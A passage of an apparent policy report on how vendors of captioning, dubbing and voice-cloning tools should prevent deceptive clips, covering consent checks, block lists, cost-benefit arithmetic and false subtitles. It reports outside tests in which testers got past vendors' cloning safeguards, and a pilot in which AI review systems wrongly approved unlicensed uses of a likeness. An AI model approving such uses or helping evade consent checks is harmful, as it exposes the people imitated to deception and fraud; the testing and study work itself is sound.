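Placing a duty on everybody matches how the clips come about, since no single party sees both the original recording and the published fake. But it leaves unclear how much each must do. WITNESS's examples concern provenance systems that expose personal data and detectors that mislabel election material, so a captioning company would learn little from them about its own duties.

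### Four tests

Each position rests on a fact that varies from one function to another, and those facts make usable tests.

1. **Does the vendor supply the false words or voice?** The camera comparison works only if the tool adds nothing false.
2. **Can it foresee the misuse?** Negligence depends on this, and so does WITNESS's design stage.
3. **Can it act before publication?** The vendor is well placed to prevent harm only if it has a chance to intervene.
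4. **What does acting cost honest users?** EFF's warning about lawful speech belongs here.

| Function | Supplies the false part? | Foreseeable? | Can act before publication? | Cost to honest users | Care to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting and reordering | No | Yes, but honest cuts look the same | Barely | High: warnings on routine edits | Little |
| Automatic captions | The words, when it errs | Yes | Yes, by prompting a review | Low | Substantial |
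| Captions typed by the user | No | Yes | Barely | Moderate: most changes are corrections | Little |
| Translated subtitles | The words, when it errs | Yes | Partly: the user may not read the language | Low to moderate | Substantial |
| Dubbing | The voice, and the words when it errs | Yes | Yes, by holding the dub for review | Moderate: delay, perhaps a translator | Substantial |
| Replacing words in a recording | The voice | Yes | Yes, by requiring the speaker's authorisation | Low for one's own voice | High |
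| Voice cloning | The voice | Yes | Yes, when the user builds the clone | Low for one's own voice, high for some others | High |
| Lip-sync dubbing | The mouth movements | Yes | Yes | Moderate: old or third-party footage | High |
| Full video generation | Voice and face, sometimes the words | Yes | Yes, by refusing real people without consent | Moderate: parody, reconstructions | High |

The second test distinguishes least between the functions, because most kinds of misuse are now foreseeable from documented cases. It matters more for particular accounts, such as one that has already been used to imitate a politician.

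The kind of care to ask for also depends on the first test. A vendor whose system supplies false words should reduce its errors and help users find them, while one whose system supplies a voice should find out whether the speaker agreed. Vendors of dubbing tools should do both.

A vendor can act before an output is published. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that OpenAI had set guardrails on its video generator Sora 2 to stop people generating well-known characters without the copyright owners' consent. A company that can block those characters can hardly claim that it cannot block imitations of real people, although private people are much harder to recognise than famous characters.

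Checking once, when the user builds a clone, may still leave gaps. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited the public documents of 93 services, most of which memorialise or simulate the dead. Information about consent or authority was thin for 82 of them, and so was information about how to object. They argue that permission given at creation does not settle what happens when a replica changes or spreads. Their audit could not detect unpublished safeguards, and memorial services are only a partial guide to voice tools. But the same problem arises when a speaker approves a clone for one advertisement and later hears it endorse a candidate.

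In the councillor's case, the tests lead to different duties for the two changes. The user typed the false subtitle, and software cannot easily distinguish it from a correction, so the vendor owes little before publication. For the cloned sentence, the vendor supplied both the voice and the mouth movements, could foresee the misuse, and could have asked for the councillor's consent first. Most of the burden would have fallen on people cloning somebody else. The vendor should therefore have checked for consent, whether or not any law required it.

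### Working out whether a check is worth its cost

A vendor that owes "high" care still has to decide how much to spend on it. Negligence law has a formula for this, which the American judge Learned Hand stated in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that users of a voice tool make one million clones a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. A consent check costs $0.10 per clone and stops 60 of the 100 deceptive ones. The check costs $100,000 a year, or about $1,667 for each deceptive clone it stops. It is worth its cost if the average deceptive clone does more harm than that.

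The same sum for a single clone is:

break-even harm = cost per clone ÷ (share that is deceptive × share of those stopped) = $0.10 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.6) ≈ $1,667

A common mistake is to leave out the last factor, which gives $1,000. That would be right only if the check caught every deceptive clone. The vendor should compare the cost of the check with the harm it prevents, not with all the harm the vendor's users do.

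The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one thing in the invented example:

| Change | Harm per clip at which the check pays |
|---|---|
| None | $1,667 |
| It also turns away 5,000 honest users, at a cost of $10 each | $2,500 |
| Half of the people it stops succeed with another tool | $3,333 |
| Only 1 clone in 100,000 is deceptive | $16,667 |
| The vendor adds a second check at the same price, which stops 10 more | $10,000 for the second check |

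The last row explains why a vendor should assess each measure separately. Two checks that look worthwhile together may include one that isn't.

Real harms vary too much for a single average to represent them. The default judgment over the Biden robocall awarded three voters $7,500 each, or $22,500 for one clip, though this is a court award, not a measured loss. Sharma and colleagues cite criminals who used synthetic versions of executives' voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. One such fraud among the 100 deceptive clones would raise the average harm to at least $350,000, far above every threshold in the table. But a crude prank that nobody believes may do negligible harm.

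Nobody has the data to replace the invented figures. An insurance executive told Snape that claims over voice cloning had been modest, and insurers have little loss history. A vendor could at least measure its own costs and refusals, but it rarely learns what happens after a clip leaves its site.

The calculation also leaves out the fact that the vendor and its customers pay the ten cents, while the harm falls on somebody who may never have heard of the tool. If courts measure harm by lost earnings, a film star's voice will also justify more protection than a teacher's, although the teacher may be less able to recover. Some people would reject the calculation altogether, because an owner's right to refuse does not normally depend on how little it costs to ask.

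Convincing fakes make it more plausible to dismiss real material as AI-made, but no one can say how much any one deceptive clone adds to that harm. Gregory reports in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* that somebody had dismissed real material this way in a third of the recent cases handled by WITNESS's forensic team. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, since some people won't try to make a deceptive clone if they know about a check.

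### Misusers can move to open-weight tools

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A consent check on a commercial website has no effect on a copy running on a laptop. According to Sharma and colleagues, recent open models offer state-of-the-art quality on local machines. If every misuser can switch to one of these models, the consent check burdens honest users without protecting anyone.

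The strength of this point depends on how many people switch, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured that. Indirect evidence suggests that convenience matters. Tech Policy Press (2025) reported a sharp rise that year in suspected AI videos reaching the WITNESS-led team, especially after the release of two commercial products, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. But these were suspected fakes, and publicity about the new models may have led people to refer more videos.

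The documented cases support the same conclusion, since every tool that researchers or the clips' makers identified was a commercial service. This evidence is also weak, because tools are easier to identify when their vendors offer public detectors.

The case for a check is weaker if blocked users can switch to another tool, but it may still hold. In the invented example, the break-even harm doubles to $3,333 if half of the blocked users succeed elsewhere, and rises to $16,667 if nine in ten do. A state-backed team would probably succeed elsewhere. A school employee with a grudge may give up when the first website refuses, or may spend an evening learning to install a free model. The possibility of switching is therefore a reason not to rely on vendors to stop organised campaigns, but it is a poor reason to drop cheap checks. It has no bearing on caption and translation errors, since the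 users in those cases are not trying to evade anything.

Lawmakers can also put some duties on the people who release and build on models. In August 2026, according to its *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS backed licence-termination clauses in a California bill as essential to stop others from removing AI disclosures. Such clauses can restrain a business that needs its licence, but not an anonymous person who already has a copy of the model. Nor can every developer meet the same duties. Gregory (2023), in *Testimony of Sam Gregory, Executive Director, WITNESS*, warned that small companies and open-source projects may lack the means to build reliable hidden watermarks, and that the largest firms could entrench their dominance as a result.

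### What strict duties cost honest users

Most synthetic media is made without malice, as Gregory told the US Senate, so honest users bear most of the burden of any safeguard. The dispute over satire under the NO FAKES Act is one example, but the same concern applies to journalism, accessibility and dubbing.

The best figures come from a neighbouring field, American copyright takedowns. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites studies in which between 5 and 70 percent of takedown notices were false or improper, and adds that many companies remove material without assessing the complaint. These figures show how sites that host finished work behave under legal threat, but not how often a voice tool would refuse a legitimate user. A refusal by the tool may also be harder to contest than a takedown, because the satirist has no published clip to defend.

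The bill's rule for tools is much narrower than Cato suggests when it describes "building a tool capable of making" a replica as illegal. But there is some basis for the fear in Techdirt's *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed* that an allegation alone could force a tool offline. Under the U.S. Senate's text, a notice can name a product as well as a clip. An app store that had registered to receive notices could lose its safe harbour if it kept the named app on sale, so it might remove the app even if the vendor had a good defence.

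Mike Masnick goes further in an August 2026 article among Techdirt's *Deepfakes stories*, calling the fear of deepfakes largely overhyped. He argues that the EU's marking rules will mostly hurt people who use AI properly, because a mark shows that they used AI but not whether they tidied a draft or fabricated something. That is a fair criticism of marks, but it does not apply to a consent check, which concerns one particular voice. The case of the principal who had to leave his school is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the fear is largely overhyped.

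American broadcasters do not share the critics' alarm about the bill's effect on journalism. In a letter described in TV Tech's *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act*, they told congressional leaders that the bill would not unduly restrict the benefits of AI. But they have an interest in its passage, since it would protect their presenters' faces and voices. Their support is also weak evidence of how the bill would affect a freelance reporter who wants to dub an interview with a source who can no longer be reached.

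Accessibility is the hardest case for a simple consent rule. Snape lists restoring speech to people with impairments among the uses of cloning. Many consent checks ask the speaker to read a sentence aloud, which a person who has lost their voice cannot do. The vendor would need another route, such as having staff review old recordings supplied with proof of identity. Each application would cost far more than ten cents, but there would be few. Without that route, the check would shut out some of the people who need cloning most.

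A court applying a rule of reasonable care can weigh these burdens, because they are part of the fourth test. Under strict liability, a vendor would owe the same damages however sensible its check was, so its safest course would be to refuse every doubtful request. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted the satirists, reporters, dubbing studios or disabled users whom vendors' checks have blocked. Vendors could produce that figure by recording refusals and successful appeals.

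## Usage policies and consent checks for real people

To know whether a speaker agreed, a vendor needs a rule against using people's voices or likenesses without their consent and a check that users follow it. Publishing the rule costs almost nothing, but the check costs money and turns away some honest customers, so vendors often prohibit more than their software checks for.

### What the published rules require

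HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) has some of the most detailed rules on consent. It lets a user clone another person's voice only with that person's "prior, explicit and informed permission". The user must keep verifiable evidence of the permission and complete any verification HeyGen requires. The rule also covers designed or modified voices that imitate an identifiable person, even if the user never uploads a recording.

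SpeechGen, an online speech generator, requires written consent under its *Voice Cloning Service Terms of Use*. The consent must name SpeechGen, state the purpose, and cover both building and using the voice clone. The user must keep the document until at least two years after deleting the clone.

According to ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*, users may make Professional Voice Clones only of their own voices, even if someone else consents to being cloned. A person who wants to let others use their voice makes the clone in their own account and shares it through a private link.

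ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, also binds people who use the company's technology through another firm's app, and it treats failed attempts to break the rules as violations. LANDR, an audio-software company in Montreal, has the strictest rule on politicians. Its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* forbids users to impersonate candidates or elected officials even with their permission. The table compares these two companies' rules with HeyGen's.

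| | ElevenLabs | HeyGen | LANDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's voice | No impersonation; Professional clones of the user's own voice only | Permission, with evidence | Consent or a legal right |
| Public figures | Software blocks prominent people | Permission and HeyGen's written approval | No candidates or elected officials at all |
| Route for the person imitated | A form for unauthorised use of a voice | An email address for removal requests | May report misuse, but gains no rights under the policy |
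| Sanctions | Removal, suspension, closure, disclosure to authorities | Removal, suspension, closure, report to authorities | Removal, suspension, cooperation with police |
| User's appeal | By contacting the company | By email, with no guaranteed reply | By contacting the company |

Vendors also have different rules on satire. Synthesia, which makes videos with AI presenters, permits respectful parodies that impersonate famous people if the user makes them with a studio or personal avatar, but not with a stock avatar. HeyGen's policy has no exception for satire and bans all political content, including political opinions. LANDR's exception for fiction covers only its rules on violence, hatred and harassment, so a comedian could not use its tools to voice an elected official in a sketch.

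A blanket ban is easier to apply than an exception for satire, because a moderator does not have to decide whether something is a joke. But it also prohibits a lot of harmless speech. Under HeyGen's wording, the councillor in the invented example could not use the tool to translate their own remarks about the playing field.

### Clauses a vendor can enforce

A vendor can enforce a policy clause if it can detect a breach from information it already holds. HeyGen knows whether it has approved a celebrity's voice, and it can check a script for signs of campaigning. ElevenLabs can see when its software has refused a clone, and because its policy also covers attempts, it can act against the account before any false clip exists.

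SpeechGen's requirement for a consent document is a borderline case. It works as a check if staff ask to see the document before they enable the clone. Otherwise, it does little more than a checkbox until someone complains, at which point a user who cannot produce the document is clearly in breach.

Other clauses mainly move responsibility to the user. Under ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)*, which apply outside Europe, users guarantee that their content will not violate anybody's rights or "cause injury to any person". The company disclaims any duty to monitor what they make. It does monitor content, with automated systems and human reviewers, but the disclaimer makes it harder to hold the company to that. Synthesia's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires business customers to moderate how voices and likenesses are used, to protect the individuals concerned and the public. HeyGen requires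 users to remove a speaker's image or voice on request from anywhere they have published it.

These clauses give the vendor grounds to close an account, and they make it harder for a user who made a false promise to claim an innocent mistake. But they bind only the vendor and the user, not the misquoted person, who never agreed to them. A guarantee from someone who registered under a false name also gives little protection.

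HeyGen is unusually candid about the limits of its consent checks. It warns in its policy that they vary by feature and do not prove that every speaker has agreed to the use of their voice. A customer who read only that HeyGen requires verified consent for voice clones might assume the checks offer more assurance than they do.

The timing of enforcement also matters, because a vendor cannot be sure of stopping a clip once users can download it. *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*, a case study from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, describes how Synthesia moderates content at the point of creation and seeks consent from the people it depicts.

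### From a ticked box to a live reading

The weakest consent check is a box that users tick to declare that they have the right to clone a voice. It may stop an employee who hadn't realised that the chief executive had to agree, but not anyone willing to lie. The consent prompt that Chinese law requires before a user edits somebody's voice or face has the same weakness, although there the vendor should at least know who ignored it.

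A spoken consent statement ties the agreement to a voice. Descript requires one, according to NBC News' *AI can steal your voice, and there's not much you can do*. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a design from a company that hosts AI models, recommends three features:

- The speaker's sentence names the model that will clone the voice.
- Part of the wording is new each time.
- The recording comes directly from a microphone, not from an uploaded file.

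Together these features link the consent to one occasion and one tool. Hugging Face acknowledges the design is not foolproof. The vendor must also compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the sample to check that the person who consented is the person in the sample.

ElevenLabs' Voice CAPTCHA generates a script, records the user reading it in real time, and compares that recording with the uploaded sample, according to the company's *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). Systems of this kind usually convert each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, calculate a similarity score for the two lists, and accept the user if the score passes a threshold.

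The check tests whether the user is the speaker rather than whether the speaker consents, so someone with permission to clone a colleague's voice would fail it. This is why ElevenLabs needs the private sharing link. It is unclear how widely the company applies the check. Its *Safety* page lists mandatory verification only for Professional clones.

A matching voice does not show that the speaker understood how the recording would be used. Lehrman and Sage, the actors who sued Lovo, willingly recorded their voices, allegedly believing the recordings were for research or test material. They might also have read a verification script if Lovo had asked. Only a statement that names the use, such as the written consent SpeechGen requires, addresses that kind of deception.

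A face match checks whether the user is the person in the video they want to alter. The user records a live image of themselves, and software compares it with the face in the footage. This suits lip-sync dubbing, where a forger starts from genuine footage of the target. It does not verify the voice, so a tool that changes both face and voice should check each of them. It also requires the vendor to collect biometric data from people who have done nothing wrong.

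Consent checks do not cover the words attributed to a person. Someone who has proved that a voice is their own can still falsely caption another person's speech, and a business with permission to clone its director can make the clone say something the director never approved.

### Setting the matching threshold

Two recordings of the same person never match perfectly, and two strangers can sound alike. Raising the match threshold therefore blocks more impostors but also rejects more honest users.

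Suppose that people make 100,000 attempts to clone a voice, 1,000 of them by impostors. At the vendor's chosen threshold, the software wrongly accepts 2 percent of impostors and wrongly refuses 3 percent of honest users. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any vendor:

- Impostors accepted: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20
- Honest users refused: 99,000 × 0.03 = 2,970

The check reduces the share of impostors from 1 in 100 attempts to about 1 in 4,800 allowed clones. However, about three-quarters of the people refused are honest, because honest users far outnumber impostors. A vendor that treated every failed match as an attempted violation and banned the account would ban about three honest customers for each impostor.

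Moving the threshold changes both numbers:

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (accepts 5% of impostors, refuses 1% of honest users) | 50 | 990 |
| Middle (2% and 3%) | 20 | 2,970 |
| Strict (0.5% and 8%) | 5 | 7,920 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops 30 more impostors and refuses 1,980 more honest users, or 66 for each additional impostor stopped. Moving from middle to strict refuses 330 more honest users for each additional impostor stopped. If a wrongful refusal costs $10, as in the earlier invented example, refusals at the middle setting cost an average of about $30 per impostor stopped, and moving to strict costs $3,300 per additional impostor. A vendor could reasonably pay $3,300 for realistic video of a politician in election week and not for a cartoon voice.

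Allowing retries helps both honest users and impostors. If three attempts were independent, only about 3 honest users would fail all of them, while 59 impostors would get through. Real attempts are not independent, because a poor microphone affects all three, so the true numbers would lie between these and the single-attempt results.

ElevenLabs limits how many times users can try to verify a voice. Its *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* tells users who have run out of attempts to wait 24 hours or ask support staff, who can reset the process if everything looks correct. It also advises them to make the live recording sound like the uploaded audio. People whose voices have changed through illness cannot easily do this, so the staff review matters most to them.

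### Block lists and private people

A block list does not depend on anyone's consent. The vendor keeps a reference for each listed voice, compares every uploaded sample with those references, and refuses any match. ElevenLabs calls its version No Go Voices and applies it to public officials, candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures". The company expands the list as elections approach and in response to users' reports.

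After the robocall that imitated President Biden, ElevenLabs started its list of barred voices with candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to GZERO Media. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the early version did not reliably block clones of even Biden's voice. The current list is much broader, but no outsider has published a test of how well it works.

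Private people cannot rely on a list of protected voices, partly because false matches increase as the list grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches a voice to a stranger's once in a million comparisons. With 500 names on the list, it would wrongly block about 1 honest upload in 2,000. With 50 million names, each upload would match about 50 strangers, so the tool would refuse everybody. The vendor would also need a voice recording of every person it meant to protect, which would threaten privacy more than most of the clips do.

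ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes the people it covers as "prominent", a word that hardly fits even a town councillor. A vendor could offer to add private people to its list once they have been imitated, which would keep the list short. This would protect them from a second clone on the same service, but not from the first.

Block lists also block legitimate uses, such as satire, and may prevent politicians from cloning their own voices. They can affect other companies' customers as well. Sync's *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service* explains an error that appears in Sync's app because ElevenLabs supplies the speech and flags famous voices. Sync cannot lift the block, so vendors that buy voices from a supplier should ask how honest customers can appeal.

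### What outside tests found

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, the American product-testing non-profit, compared voice cloning tools from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the six "fail to take basic steps" against unauthorised cloning. According to eWeek, those four were ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, which relied on users to confirm that they had the right to clone a voice.

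Some press reports put the number of companies without an effective check at five. They count the four that had no real check plus Resemble AI, whose technical check the testers got past. NBC News described Descript's consent statement as the only "somewhat effective" safeguard among the six companies.

The testers also found that Descript, which had the best consent check, asked customers only for a name and an email address, as did Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds*. Consumer Reports recommended that the companies also collect credit card details, so that someone could trace a fraudulent clip to a person.

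In its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025), Consumer Reports asked the FTC to finish its rule on impersonating individuals and asked state attorneys general to investigate the six apps.

In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse, tested voice-cloning tools after running a similar test on image generators. It told Michigan Public (2024) that the image generators had more guardrails than the voice-cloning tools.

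The most detailed recent test covers one company, Speechify. Law students at UCLA tried its free and paid products for the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. They cloned one private person and one public figure who had not licensed a voice to the company, then entered scripts from known frauds, including a false delivery fee and a grandchild's plea for bail money. They also made a Biden clone deliver the New Hampshire robocall message.

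The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 27, 2026) alleges that the tool produced all of these. Speechify asks users to read a script and tick a box, but the complaint argues that neither step verifies consent and that presenting an ineffective safeguard as a real one is itself deceptive.

The complaint is an advocate's document, and it does not give a failure rate because the students did not count successes and failures across a fixed number of attempts. But it shows that 16 months after Consumer Reports named the company, testers could still clone the voices of people who had not agreed, including the voice from the most famous case in the field.

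ElevenLabs now describes a live voice comparison, the kind of technical confirmation Consumer Reports asked for, but no independent retest has confirmed how well it works. Lovo is in liquidation. Nobody appears to have repeated the full six-company comparison.

All these tests measured only whether testers could get through. A tool that refused everyone would have passed, so the tests cannot show whether a vendor set its threshold sensibly. A better test would also include honest users, such as people with accents, poor microphones and speech impairments, and count how many the tool turned away.

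### When the speaker withdraws consent

Consent can end after a check has recorded it. HeyGen tells users to stop generating and sharing when permission expires or the speaker withdraws it, and lets the person depicted ask the company for removal at any time. SpeechGen's terms also let the speaker withdraw consent at any time.

A vendor can immediately disable a clone stored on its own servers. For files that users have already downloaded, it can only require the users to take them down, as HeyGen does.

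The speaker may have trouble deleting even the clone. ElevenLabs lets users delete voice models through the accounts that made them, so a speaker whose former employer holds the account must use the form for unauthorised voices and wait for a decision. The private sharing link is better in this respect because the clone stays in the speaker's own account.

Recordings are even harder to withdraw. ElevenLabs' terms outside Europe give the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use a customer's content, including their voice, to run and improve its services. The company promises not to sell the voice separately without permission. Customers can opt out of having their content used for training, but this does not undo earlier use. They can also ask the company to delete personal data where the law requires it.

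A vendor can make withdrawal of consent workable by storing the speaker's contact details, the agreed purpose and an end date with the voice clone, and checking them each time somebody generates speech.

### Why a provenance record is not permission

Vendors increasingly use AI systems to review requests, and a November 2026 pilot tested whether such systems can apply a consent record correctly. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) ran 1,014 trials on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi, using the researcher's own face with signed self-consent. In most trials, the system reviewed requests for an image platform. It received a picture, a request from a fictional company and a licence record, and had to allow the use, block it or ask for verification.

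When the prompt stated that any use needed valid permission, the systems allowed all 60 properly licensed requests in the main test. They allowed none in the 540 trials where the licence was missing, refused, withdrawn or limited to another purpose.

Ren asked the systems, without stating a rule, to write an advertising brief featuring the person. They wrote one in 12 of 75 trials that lacked valid permission. ChatGPT wrote nine of these and added a caveat about the licence to each. No system wrote one when the person had refused or withdrawn consent.

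The failure came from a provenance mark. Ren gave the systems a text record of where the picture came from, for a request to use it in a skincare advertisement with no licence on file:

| What the system received | Requests wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| No provenance record | 0 of 29 |
| A provenance record | 5 of 30 |
| A provenance record that also named the company as the file's copyright holder | 8 of 30 |

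All 13 wrong approvals involved a portrait that ChatGPT had generated from Ren's photograph, not the photograph itself. The stated reason was always that an AI-generated picture does not show a real person, so the rule on likenesses did not apply. The systems did not mistake the record for a licence, and nine of the 13 answers also marked the use as not authorised. An explicit refusal from the person overrode the record in all 30 trials that included one.

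Ren tested one face and one generated portrait, without audio, and ran each combination three times. The pilot therefore shows that the mistake happens, but not how often. Four of the five systems made it at least once. Only Claude did not, and its maker also supplied the agent that ran the trials, although these decisions were scored mechanically.

The mistake matters for vendors because the marks that EU, Indian and Chinese law now require will put an "AI-generated" record on far more files. If a user uploads a synthetic clip of the councillor for further editing, the mark could weaken the review. Ren recommends that policies cover any depiction of an identifiable person, including AI-generated depictions, and that reviewers establish whose likeness it is before considering where the file came from. The pilot also suggests that vendors should include the consent rule in every request to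 an AI reviewer, since the systems were much less reliable when they were not given it.

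## Captions, subtitles and translated speech

Consent checks test a voice or a face, so they do not apply when somebody changes only the words on the screen. The picture and sound in a clip with false subtitles can be genuine, in which case a voice detector will correctly classify the speech as real and there is no synthetic audio to carry a watermark. Such clips mislead people who do not understand the language, cannot hear the sound or have turned it off.

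### Invented subtitles

In March 2021 a TikTok video showed 31 seconds of a speech by the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, with English subtitles that had him calling Joe Biden a weak president, a "thug" and a "coward". According to *Viral TikTok video of Kim Jong Un uses made-up English subtitles* (McCarthy, 2021), the footage came from a military parade in October 2020, before Biden won the election, and Kim was greeting the soldiers and delegates. A professor of Korean translation told McCarthy that not one word of the subtitles matched what Kim said.

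Fabricated Chinese subtitles have appeared repeatedly on Vladimir Putin's speeches. In the autumn of 2024, subtitles on a 17-second clip on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, made Putin appear to threaten to make Japan disappear from the world map. In November, a clip of a different speech appeared on WeChat with identical subtitles, according to Annie Lab's fact-check *False*. Putin was telling war veterans how quickly people forget bad things in the first clip, and describing arrests after the terrorist attack on a Moscow concert hall in the second. The two Douyin posts of the first clip received more than 100,000 likes.

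A year earlier, Annie Lab had found the same method in two clips that had Putin threatening to join a war against Israel. Both speeches predated that war. One, from June 2023, was about the mutiny by the Wagner mercenary group. The Taiwanese fact-checkers MyGoPen also found that speech with subtitles in which he threatened Japan over waste water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Footage is easy to reuse in this way because a forger does not have to match the subtitles to a voice or a mouth.

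The fact-checkers could expose these clips because the Kremlin publishes its footage with transcripts in Russian and English. They searched for matching images, found the original and read what Putin had said at that point.

### The subtitles on Ilhan Omar's speech

The subtitles on a speech by Democratic US Representative Ilhan Omar are a harder case because they distorted a real passage. On January 27, 2024, she spoke in Somali to constituents in Minneapolis. Ethiopia had just made a deal for access to the sea with Somaliland, a breakaway region of Somalia, and Omar opposed it. Somaliland's deputy foreign minister, Rhoda Elmi, translated the speech and posted it, according to Sahan Journal.

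In Elmi's English subtitles, Omar described Somalis as "Somalians first, Muslims second" and said that the US government must follow their orders. Tom Emmer, a Republican leader in the House, called for Omar to resign. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called for her to be expelled from Congress and deported.

For *Rep. Ilhan Omar says translation of her comments is inaccurate*, Asiedu (2024) asked Jibril Mohamed, a registered court interpreter, to check the subtitles on Omar's speech. Mohamed found that Omar had described people who know they are Somalis and Muslims, without ranking one identity above the other. The Dispatch's *Faulty Translation of a Speech Leads to Criticisms of Rep. Ilhan Omar* reports that the Minnesota Reformer, a local news site, obtained two independent translations that also contradicted the subtitles.

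The translators did not agree on every word, however. These are four versions of what Omar said about the US government:

| Translator | The US government... |
|---|---|
| The version critics shared | "will do what we want, nothing else. They must follow our orders" |
| Abdirashid Hashi, a former Somali official | "will do what we ask it to do" |
| The Minnesota Reformer's translation | "will do what we tell the U.S. government to do" |
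| Fanah Adam, a Somali language instructor | "is doing what we ask to do with us" |

The last three do not mention orders. But "tell" is closer than "ask" to the hostile version, and both come from people trying to be accurate. In Adam's full translation, Omar also hopes that Somalia will one day find its "missing lands". This is the closest the speech comes to another circulating claim, that Omar's top priority was to expand Somalia's territory. Mohamed found that Omar had stated no such priority.

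The Reformer published its translations on February 1. Later that day, the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene read the false lines aloud in the House. According to the Reformer's editor, even the news story Emmer had shared carried a warning that its publisher could not confirm the translation.

None of the fact-checks of Kim, Putin or Omar names a captioning tool. Identifying one would probably add little, because any editor that can place text over a video would have been enough. The people who wrote the words were responsible for them, and in Omar's case the translator was known from the start.

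### How recognition systems invent words

A speech recogniser can get a speaker's words wrong without anyone intending to falsify them. A typical modern one has two parts. One converts the sound into numbers that describe it. The other writes the text piece by piece, calculating at each step which piece is most probable given the sound and the text so far.

Using the earlier text helps the system tell "their" from "there", but it can also lead the system to write fluent sentences that nobody spoke. When the sound is faint, or there is only silence or noise, the audio hardly limits the choice of words, so the system writes whatever usually comes next in its training data.

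If the councillor in the invented example mumbles the start of "I won't vote for the sale", the sound might favour "won't" over "want to" by 3 to 2. But in ordinary text, "I want to" is twice as common as "I won't". The combined odds are (2 × 2) to (1 × 3), or 4 to 3, in favour of "want to". The app therefore writes "I want to vote for the sale", to which it assigns a probability of 57 percent. These figures are invented, and real systems do not separate the two kinds of evidence so neatly, but the example shows how a fluent caption can reverse a statement.

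*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, brought wide attention to the problem of invented text in automatic transcripts. It found that inventions were more common in transcripts of people who pause for longer, as many people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, do. The finding makes sense because a long pause gives the system no words to transcribe.

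A 2026 test by Barański and colleagues found that newer models still do this, but its clips were too difficult to show how often it happens in everyday captioning. A vendor could measure its own rate by checking a random sample of its captions against the audio.

On November 5, 2025, a woman testifying to Honolulu's city council about a ranch development said, "Don't let the Hawaiian names fool you." The YouTube captions read, "Don't let Hawaiian Kam Napier fool you." Kam Napier is a local editor and columnist who had never published anything on the subject (Napier 2025, *Pipikaula Corner*). Colleagues and Napier's wife saw the same line on their own computers.

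Napier suspects that Google trained its captioning system on local news, where his name is common, but he reports no explanation from YouTube. The caption misquoted the witness and made a journalist the target of a public warning. The error came to light because a reporter going through the nearly three-and-a-half-hour video happened to work for Napier.

### How translation adds errors

Translated subtitles combine errors from speech recognition and translation. If each stage gets 19 sentences in 20 right and the errors are independent, about 1 sentence in 10 comes out wrong.

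Some translation errors arise because languages require different information. A Chinese or Japanese speaker can leave out the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear. English normally needs one, so the system has to supply it. If it supplies "I" in a sentence about somebody else taking money, the subtitle falsely shows the speaker admitting to taking it.

Recognition errors are easier to measure than translation errors because there is usually one correct transcript. A translation can differ from a reference in many words and still be fair, as the versions of Omar's remarks show, while one wrong pronoun can be a serious error. A vendor that only counts differing words will miss this distinction. A better test would be to ask bilingual reviewers whether the speaker would accept the subtitle as their own statement.

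### What EU law leaves out

The EU AI Act's general duty to mark synthetic media mostly does not cover captions. The exemption for translations came late. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still listed AI-generated translations of text among the changes that vendors would have to mark. A partner at the law firm Bird & Bird read the draft as covering even a single-purpose translation engine (Conventus Law, 2026).

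In the final text of July 2026, the European Commission moved translations to the list of changes exempt from marking, which also includes transcriptions of conversations. Summaries stayed on the list of changes that need marking. Neither list names subtitles, but the exemption probably covers them because they are normally transcripts or translations. A separate exemption for "image captions" covers very short outputs such as labels and has little to do with speech.

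The exemption from marking rests on the idea that transcribing or translating speech leaves its meaning unchanged. A hallucinated sentence changes the meaning, so a lawyer could argue that a faulty caption loses the exemption. That argument would have little practical effect, because a vendor that knew which lines were wrong would correct them instead of marking them. The exemption does not cover dubbing, so if a tool speaks the same mistranslation in a copy of the speaker's voice, the vendor has to mark the output.

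The AI Act also has a rule on published text, which may still apply to some subtitles. Organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission gives an AI-supported translation of an article, checked by a person, as one example of adequate review, which implies that an unchecked translation may need a label.

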